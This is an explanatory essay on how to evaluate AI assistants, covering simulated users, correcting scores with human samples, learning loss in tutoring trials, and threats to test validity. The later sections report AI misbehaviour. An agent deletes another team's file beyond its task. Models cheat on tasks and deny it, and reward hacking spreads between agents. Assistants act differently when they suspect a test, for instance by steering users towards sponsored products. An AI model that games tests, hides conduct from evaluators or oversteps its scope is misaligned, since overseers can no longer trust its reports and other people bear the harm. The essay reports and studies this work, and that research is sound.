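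The profiles also made τ-bench harder. With GPT-4.1 as the assistant, they lowered the average success rate by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. In one case, the customer was supposed to cancel two bookings but tersely asked to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the assistant cancelled four. Real customers can be just as vague, but Zhu and colleagues had no results from people on these tasks, so they couldn't tell whether the lower rates were more accurate.

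In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) made that comparison using 483 of the human conversations from one of the earlier τ-bench studies. The assistant, GPT-5.2, had succeeded in 61% of them. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between its success rate with simulated customers and that 61%.

| Model playing the customer | No profile | RealUserSim profile | CUE profile |
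|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |

CUE, Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, learns a numerical summary of how people behave in a conversation, generates new summaries, and turns each one into instructions for the model. RealUserSim's profiles made the success rate less accurate with two of the three models, while CUE's made it less accurate with one and barely changed it with another.

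A profile can make the model playing the customer neglect its task. When Gemini played the customer with RealUserSim's profiles, the share of failures that were the customer's fault differed from the share with real customers by 63 percentage points, compared with 12 without a profile. A rival team ran this test, but the results also count against that team's own method. Kantharuban and Mueller conclude that evaluators should check success rates directly instead of assuming that a more human-like customer makes them more accurate.

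### Training on people's messages

Another approach is to *fine-tune* a model, or train it further, to predict what real users wrote next. Chang and colleagues tried this with ChatBench, in which people answered 396 exam questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

A simulated user might be worth having because a model's accuracy alone doesn't reliably predict how accurate people are with its help. In one study, the correlation between the two on a question was only about 0.45, when it would have been around 0.9 if talking to a person had made no difference. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone, but the gap shrank to 9 points when people used the models straight away, and to 5 when people tried the question themselves first. An evaluator who looked only at the solo scores would greatly overestimate how much users gain from the better model.

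The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o to play the user, using conversations about 237 of the questions, and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how well each method predicted people's accuracy on the new questions.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o as assistant | Correlation, Llama as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

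Before fine-tuning, the simulated user made too few human mistakes, and far too many questions had perfect accuracy. Fine-tuning reduced its average error from 19 to 15 percentage points with GPT-4o as the assistant, and from 23 to 17 with Llama. For Llama, though, testing the assistant without a simulated user worked almost as well, with a correlation of 0.61 and an average error of 20 points.

Fine-tuned simulated users also tend to stray from their assigned goal. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) divides each user's goal into parts and records when the user reveals each one. In real conversations, 6.9% of user turns revealed no part of the goal. For most fine-tuned simulated users, the figure was between 18.6% and 50.5%.

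Models given only written instructions made the opposite mistake and revealed too much in their first message. Real people revealed 56% of what they wanted in theirs. A new fine-tuned model, UserLM-2.0, came closest to the human pattern and had covered 90% of the goal by the end. People still used only 34 words for each part of the goal, 40% fewer than any simulated user.

### Predicting the reaction before the reply

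A model that learns to copy people's wording can miss what they mean. Someone who dislikes a plan might write "bad idea" one day and something sarcastic the next. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to predict both a message and the reaction behind it.

The model predicts six things about the person: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating. During training, a second language model scores each prediction by how well it fits what the person really wrote, and high-scoring predictions become more likely. When the trained model answers as that person, it first reasons about these six things and then writes the reply.

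Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on six sets of real messages, including news comments, book reviews and emails. On average, its replies scored 16.3% higher than the best alternative for matching the points people had made. But all the scores were low, and HumanLM's averaged only 13.2 out of 100. The gain was smallest in conversations with AI assistants, which matter most for testing advice. The score there rose from 5.83 to 6.08.

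In another test, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then rated replies that three models had written on their behalf. HumanLM's reply was the most similar to the person's own 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. This result is better, but it covers a single opinion on someone else's problem, not a conversation in which the person needs help.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to assess the assistant privately before each reply. In one example, the assistant misunderstands a user who wants help connecting to an app. The simulated user privately notes the misunderstanding, rates the answer 2 out of 5 and then writes only "try something different". An evaluator who saw just the message would have to guess how bad the answer was.

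Real users don't write such notes, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them for the training conversations by inferring what each user had thought. The team then checked the simulated ratings against real ones, using the 909 conversations about maths and writing from *SimulatorArena*.

| Size of the model playing the user | Correlation with people's ratings, instructions only | Correlation after training with private assessments |
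|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.38 (no significant gain) |

The private assessments didn't help the models complain when real users would. On a 100-point score for matching when real users criticised the assistant, the middle-sized model got 73.0 with private assessments and 74.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 79.0 with instructions alone. The ratings measure satisfaction, so an evaluator still has to score the payoff of the advice separately.

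### Mixing several simulated users

Even a convincing simulated user is a problem if every conversation is with the same sort of person. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks, using 5,000 real conversations for each.

For every conversation, a language model described the user's behaviour, such as how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. A program then sorted the descriptions of real and simulated users together into 500 groups of similar behaviour. If 4% of real users but only 0.5% of simulated ones fall into a group of terse, businesslike users, the simulation has too few users of that kind. To check the groups, 15 people were shown sets of three descriptions, two from the same group and one from another,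 and they identified the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

The team combined the differences across all the groups into one number, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If P is a group's share of real conversations, Q is its share of simulated ones and M is the average of the two, then:

Divergence = ½ × sum of P log(P / M) + ½ × sum of Q log(Q / M)

The difference between two sets of users is zero when every group has the same share in both. Comparing two sets of real users gave 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing, so simulated users can't be expected to score lower than that.

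| Simulated user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (fine-tuned on real users) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Of the 24, Gemini 3.1 Pro diverged least from real users in coding conversations, and UserLM-8b diverged least in writing conversations. UserLM-8b had an advantage, though, because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Larger models weren't reliably better, and Llama 3.1 8B came closer to real users than Llama 3.3 70B did. In the coding conversations, Gemini often failed to reproduce terse, commanding users and added too many greetings and thanks.

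The team mixed two models by picking one at random to play the user in each conversation. Mixing helps when the models have different faults. For example, if one produces too many chatty users and the other too few, the mixture can come close to the right number. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, gave a worse result than using Gemma alone.

The improvement was small. The best mixture closed about 9% of the gap between the best single model and the real-user level for coding, and about 3% for writing. Mehri and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether a mixture gives a more accurate success rate.

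Evaluators can also discard faulty simulated conversations before calculating a score. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted faults in simulated users and tested this filtering on users who favoured one assistant. When they set each method's cutoff to let through 5% of the faulty sets of conversations, their own method kept 98% of the sound sets and the best earlier method kept 10%. A filter removes only the conversations whose faults it can detect, and they had designed theirs with these faults in mind.

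### Trying an unfamiliar assistant

An evaluator usually wants to test a new assistant, but records contain only people's reactions to older ones. A simulated user trained on reactions to a helpful chatbot may not accurately imitate how people respond to a bad one.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely simulated users resemble real ones. The researchers paid 897 people to look for clothes and shoes as if shopping for themselves, which produced 4,146 conversations. A computer sent about 80% of the shopping tasks to a good assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one, without telling the shoppers. The bad assistant misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and used a weakened product search. Afterwards, the shoppers reviewed each turn and reported how they had felt.

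People's average frustration score rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and their satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. They also accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, although that drop was not statistically significant.

The team then built three simulated shoppers. The first worked only from written instructions, including one to leave if it became too annoyed. The second also saw three similar real conversations before each message, and the third was a model fine-tuned on real conversations. For the main test, the second and third learned only from conversations with the good assistant and then shopped with the bad one.

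Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a shorter account for Google also titled *ConvApparel*, report that the simulated shopper given only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The other two had never seen the bad assistant, but they still became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as real people had.

None of the three sounded human. A program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being real. Even a simple program that looked only at single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time.

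For an evaluator, the right reaction is worth more than the right style. Suppose people find a suitable coat in 60% of conversations with a good assistant and 40% with a bad one. One simulated shopper writes exactly like a person but patiently rephrases every request until even the bad assistant understands, so it succeeds 60% and 58% of the time. Another sounds like a machine but gives up about as easily as people do, and succeeds 65% and 45% of the time. The second shopper correctly shows that the good assistant is 20 points better, while the first makes the two look almost equal. (These figures are invented.)

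The real test didn't measure whether shoppers ended up with suitable clothes. It also used only one kind of bad assistant, so, as Meshi and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how simulated shoppers would react to one that is long-winded or repetitive. A language model estimated the simulated shoppers' feelings from the text. When the team checked this model on real conversations, it exaggerated the difference between the two assistants, so the direction of the shoppers' reactions is more certain than the size.

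### Correcting the score with a small human sample

An evaluator can also accept that the simulated users are wrong, measure by how much, and correct for it. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 70% of 2,000 simulated runs. The evaluator draws 100 of the same tasks at random and has people do them too. On those tasks, the assistant succeeds with 72% of the simulated users and 60% of the people. Then:

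Corrected rate = 70% + (60% − 72%) = 58%

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, a more general version for the output of machine-learning models.

The corrected rate has two sources of error. The first is chance in the 2,000 simulated runs, which gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or 2 percentage points. The second is chance in the 12-point correction, which comes from only 100 tasks. Its size depends on how often the simulated user and the person get different results on the same task. If only the simulated user succeeds on 20 tasks and only the person on 8, the margin is:

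1.96 × √((0.28 − 0.12²) / 100) = 10 points

Together, the two sources of error give a margin of just over 10 points. Running 20,000 simulations instead of 2,000 would hardly change it, because that reduces only the smaller error. Having people do 400 tasks instead of 100 would cut it to about 5 points.

The simulation didn't help in this example, because the 100 people alone give an estimate of 60%, also with a margin of about 10 points. Simulated runs help only if they predict which tasks people will fail. If the simulated user and the people had disagreed on only 12 tasks, with the simulated user succeeding on all 12, the corrected rate would still be 58% but the margin would be about 7 points.

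When the predictions are mediocre, the evaluator can give them less weight:

Corrected rate = 60% + w × (70% − 72%)

With w = 1, this is the same as the first formula, and with w = 0 the simulation has no effect. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.4, which gives 59% with a margin of about 9 points. The simulation improves the estimate, but by less than one might expect from 2,000 runs.

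The correction also applies only to the assistant that real people used. If the evaluator subtracts the same 12 points from a new assistant's score, she assumes the simulated users are equally wrong about both. The patient shopper in the coat example has no error with the good assistant and an 18-point error with the bad one, so a correction based on the good assistant would leave the bad one's score 18 points too high.

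## When does a correctly scored payoff give the wrong verdict?

An evaluator can use real people, score their decisions correctly and still recommend the wrong assistant. For example, the test may end before the harm appears, or cover only the decisions that an assistant is good at. Neither problem is a technical fault like the decoder's misreading of GPT-5.5's intervals.

### What people can do once the assistant is gone

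A student who gets all her homework right with an assistant's help has a high payoff that evening. If she sits an exam without the assistant a month later, the evaluator also needs to know what she can do alone.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants worked through a series of fraction problems or reading questions. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others had no help. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 already had each problem's solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

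The table shows the results for those last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The team excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that check by copying. That check and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak students stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the team based exclusions on a short test that everyone first took alone. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, the gap shrank to six points, and the difference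 in skipping was no longer significant.

How people used the assistant may have affected how well they did later. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. But people chose how to use the assistant. The few who ignored it solved 89%, well above the group without AI, so they were probably more able or motivated from the start, even though scores on the short first test didn't differ significantly.

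The experiments don't show that the AI damaged anyone's ability. People without it had just solved 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves, and that extra practice might explain their lead. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so they don't know whether the effect lasts.

Whether a loss of this kind should change the verdict depends on how often the user will have to manage alone. Suppose people solve 90% of problems with the assistant (an invented figure), and the second experiment's other figures hold for good. The assistant then adds 13 points whenever it is available and costs 6 whenever it isn't. If a share *s* of later problems is unaided:

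Benefit = (1 − s) × 13 − s × 6

The benefit is positive when *s* is below about 68%. For an exam, where *s* is 100%, the benefit is −6. Someone who buys a laptop every five years and can always ask a chatbot loses little by forgetting what it told her.

### Trials of AI tutors

Testing people without the assistant matters most when the assistant is used for tutoring. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved students' performance in maths practice by 48%, but they did 17% worse than the comparison group in an exam without it. An evaluator who scored only the practice sessions would have recommended the assistant. According to Liu and colleagues, a version that guided students instead of just giving answers reduced the harm.

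More recent trials with tutors built for teaching have had better results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Google's own Guided Learning feature in Gemini, with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Researchers asked teachers to use the feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The AEA RCT Registry lists 24 classrooms with the tool and 24 without. Access raised maths results by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. With so few classrooms, the true effect could be from about 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

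*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller gains in a two-year trial at 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen students practised on the learning site Khan Academy during daily remedial maths sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, had instructions to coach them without giving answers. The estimated gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, similar to the gain from Khan Academy without AI.

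The Tennessee tutor couldn't do students' homework for them, but students rarely asked it for help. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median student messaged it in only 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

University students can also learn more with AI, even when the exam excludes it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. Classes whose instructors had designed an AI tool improved by 0.32 standard deviations relative to other classes (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59). *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) gave 334 university students either a textbook alone, an AI tutor they could use only after reading, or unrestricted access to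 the tutor. Tutoring improved learning, and students didn't read less.

These effects don't rank the tutors, because the trials differ in the students' age, the length of use and what the tutor was compared with. A tutor that beats an ordinary lesson may add nothing to a good set of practice problems. *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutoring with both human tutoring and no tutoring. It reports equal gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an admission test for graduate school.

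A test of advice can use the same design. After one group has made a few decisions with the assistant, the evaluator removes it and gives that group and a comparison group the same new decision, preferably some weeks later. When the Behavioural Insights Team did this straight after its scenarios on sunk costs and decoys, the groups didn't differ significantly. The comparison group needs equal practice and a similar screen, or the evaluator may mistake the effect of an unfamiliar layout for a loss of skill. To keep the screens similar, Liu and colleagues gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, then removed that too.

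### Costs that the score leaves out

Of the downsides a payoff leaves out, the user's time is the easiest to add. Suppose two assistants help a student choose a laptop. With assistant A, she talks for 45 minutes and makes a purchase worth $60 more to her than the one she would have made alone. With assistant B, she talks for 15 minutes and gains $45.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
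| Gain from the purchase | $60 | $45 |
| Time taken | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Net gain if an hour of her time is worth $20 | $45 | $40 |
| Net gain if an hour of her time is worth $40 | $30 | $35 |

Assistant A earns the user $15 more than Assistant B but takes half an hour more of her time, so B is better if her time is worth more than $30 an hour. Since people value their time differently, there may be no single winner. Publishing the payoff and the time separately lets readers apply their own hourly rate, which is better than hiding one rate inside a combined score.

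Less time isn't always better, however. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and concluded that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. A score that counted the saved time as a benefit would have rewarded the assistant even though students learned less. The study compares situations that arose naturally, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial.

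An assistant can also improve its payoff by intruding on the user's privacy. In *PersonaChatBench*, assistants scored higher with talkative patients than with private ones because they had more information. A test that scores only the payoff gives an assistant no reason to stop asking personal questions. An evaluator can check which questions were worth asking by removing one personal fact at a time from the conversation and seeing whether the recommendation changes. For example, an assistant didn't need to ask about the student's income if it recommends the same laptop whatever she answers.

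The value of control is harder to measure in money. Some players of the chip-trading game apparently gave up about 70 cents to keep making their own offers. An evaluator could tell people what they had earned under each arrangement, then let them choose one for a final round at several prices. Their choices would show roughly how much money they would give up for control, as long as the stakes were similar to those of the real decision.

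A correctly scored payoff can give the wrong verdict when helping the user harms someone else. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using. The person who asked got the space, so a score based on that request alone would have been perfect. The chip game avoids this problem by adding up the gains of all three players. When the harm to others is serious, a test can fail the run outright, so that no payoff to the user can make up for it.

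### Assistants that suspect a test or cheat in it

A test shows how an assistant behaves in real use only if the assistant behaves the same way during the test. It may behave differently if a scripted user reveals that it is being tested. For example, few real shops have a customer like the lottery winner in τ-bench, so an assistant could recognize that scenario as a test.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant steers users towards sponsored products in 20% of conversations it believes are real but only 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 90% of test conversations and 10% of real ones, the evaluator will measure a steering rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, while the rate in real use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%. Running more test conversations would make the 2.9% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

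The evaluator can search the assistant's reasoning for remarks about being tested and score those conversations separately, but an assistant may suspect a test without writing that down. A test is harder to recognise if the participants bring real problems of their own, or if the evaluator checks a sample of ordinary conversations, with the users' agreement, to see whether the assistant gives the same kind of advice there.

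Some assistants earn the score without doing the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's findings on five leading models in cybersecurity tasks. The institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside a task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. All five models cheated without being instructed to, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because it used another language model to look for cheating, and that model may have missed some cases.

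In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary agent tasks. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes results that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
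| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be luck, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be luck. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

The rates come from agents doing tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how often an adviser would cheat. An assistant that can only talk has fewer opportunities to cheat, because a person still has to act on its advice. The risk is greater when the assistant also makes the purchase or changes the records that determine its score.

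The instructions and the setting can also affect how often models cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents who saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Evaluators should therefore keep runs separate so that an assistant can't see what earlier ones did.

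Designers can make cheating easier to count by building known opportunities for it into the tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with an adapted set of computer tasks, and a program can record when a model takes one of these opportunities. This avoids relying on a judge, but it can't count cheating that the designer didn't anticipate.

Sometimes the assistant finds the answer instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term *solution contamination* for cases in which an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. Answers that leak into backtests of forecasters have the same effect. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its analysis tool found, but it warns that the tool may have missed others.

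### Decisions that are easy to check

Researchers test advice about laptops and next month's interest rates partly because they can score it. People also ask whether to leave a marriage or how to care for an ageing parent, and nobody has a set of correct answers to score that advice against.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a related argument about AI that does AI research. They say most evaluations in that field use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that there is a "growing chasm" between performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. If so, good results on checkable tasks would be a poor guide to performance on open-ended ones.

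As evidence, they cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which researchers gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The difference between these two parts of the job is clear, but the test covered only two papers.

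Kapoor and colleagues don't discuss personal advice, and the same gap may not exist there, but the selection problem is the same. Suppose an assistant improves people's decisions by 10 points on the 20% of questions that researchers can check, and makes them 2 points worse on the other 80%. Its average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 points, but researchers would publish a benefit of 10 points.

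One reply is that we learn more from measuring the benefit of advice on a narrow set of decisions than from rating advice on everything. Ratings of open-ended advice cover more decisions, but no outcome shows whether the ratings are right. When researchers have had both ratings and measured benefits, the two have often conflicted. In the simulated fund market, for example, the best-rated advice didn't leave investors best off.

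I find this reply convincing for advice about laptops, where we at least know the benefit, but it doesn't justify extending the result to advice about marriages. We can also use a checked task to test the judge, by seeing whether it rates the advice that led to better outcomes higher. A judge that fails this test on laptops shouldn't be trusted on marriages, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will judge marriage advice well.

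Another option is to test fewer cases in more detail. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent asked to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded after one avoidable human intervention. The researchers recommend recording every such intervention, reporting costs and releasing the logs, so that others can see how much of the success was due to the agent. A test of advice might similarly follow a few people through a whole house purchase. Such cases can reveal problems that a quiz would miss, but a handful of them can't provide a precise estimate of the average benefit.

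### Training on the test

Developers can also train an assistant in the environment that evaluators use to test it, since a scored payoff is a convenient reward. The assistant may then learn patterns specific to that environment. In the laptop shop, the cheapest machine that meets the buyer's one requirement always scores highest. After practising there thousands of times, an assistant could learn to recommend the cheapest suitable laptop without asking about anything else. Its score would rise, but it would give worse advice to a real student who also cares about battery life.

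*Held-out tasks* are tasks that the developer never sees. *Fresh hidden states* keep the task but change the facts behind it, so the shop gets new prices and specifications before each conversation. Both make remembered answers useless. But fresh states alone don't catch the habit of recommending the cheapest suitable laptop, because that habit works with any prices. To catch it, the evaluator also has to change the rule, for example by giving some buyers a second requirement that they mention only when asked.

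Comparing scores on public and private tasks gives an idea of how much an assistant has learned about the test. Suppose a new assistant scores 90 on the public tasks and 75 on the private ones. The private tasks might just be harder. But if an older assistant, released before the public tasks existed, scores 70 on both, then they are about equally hard, and the new assistant's real improvement is nearer 5 points than 20. (These figures are invented too.)

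Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't enter training data, and the study of open-ended research used two unpublished papers for much the same reason. Live forecasting questions offer stronger protection, because even their writers don't know the answers yet. There is little direct evidence of how much training data inflates scores on advice. The nearest example is the cheap-talk game, where the models that gave the right intervals may have remembered a well-known formula.

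Training in a faulty environment can also do harm outside it. Faisal reports that, in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A developer who wants to train on payoffs therefore has to look for ways a model could cheat before training starts, not just before the final test.

When tasks are private, outsiders can't check the answer key. Outside researchers found wrong answers in τ-bench because its tasks were public. An evaluator can get some of the advantages of both private and public tasks by using each batch privately for a limited time, then publishing it with the conversations and scores and replacing it with a new batch.
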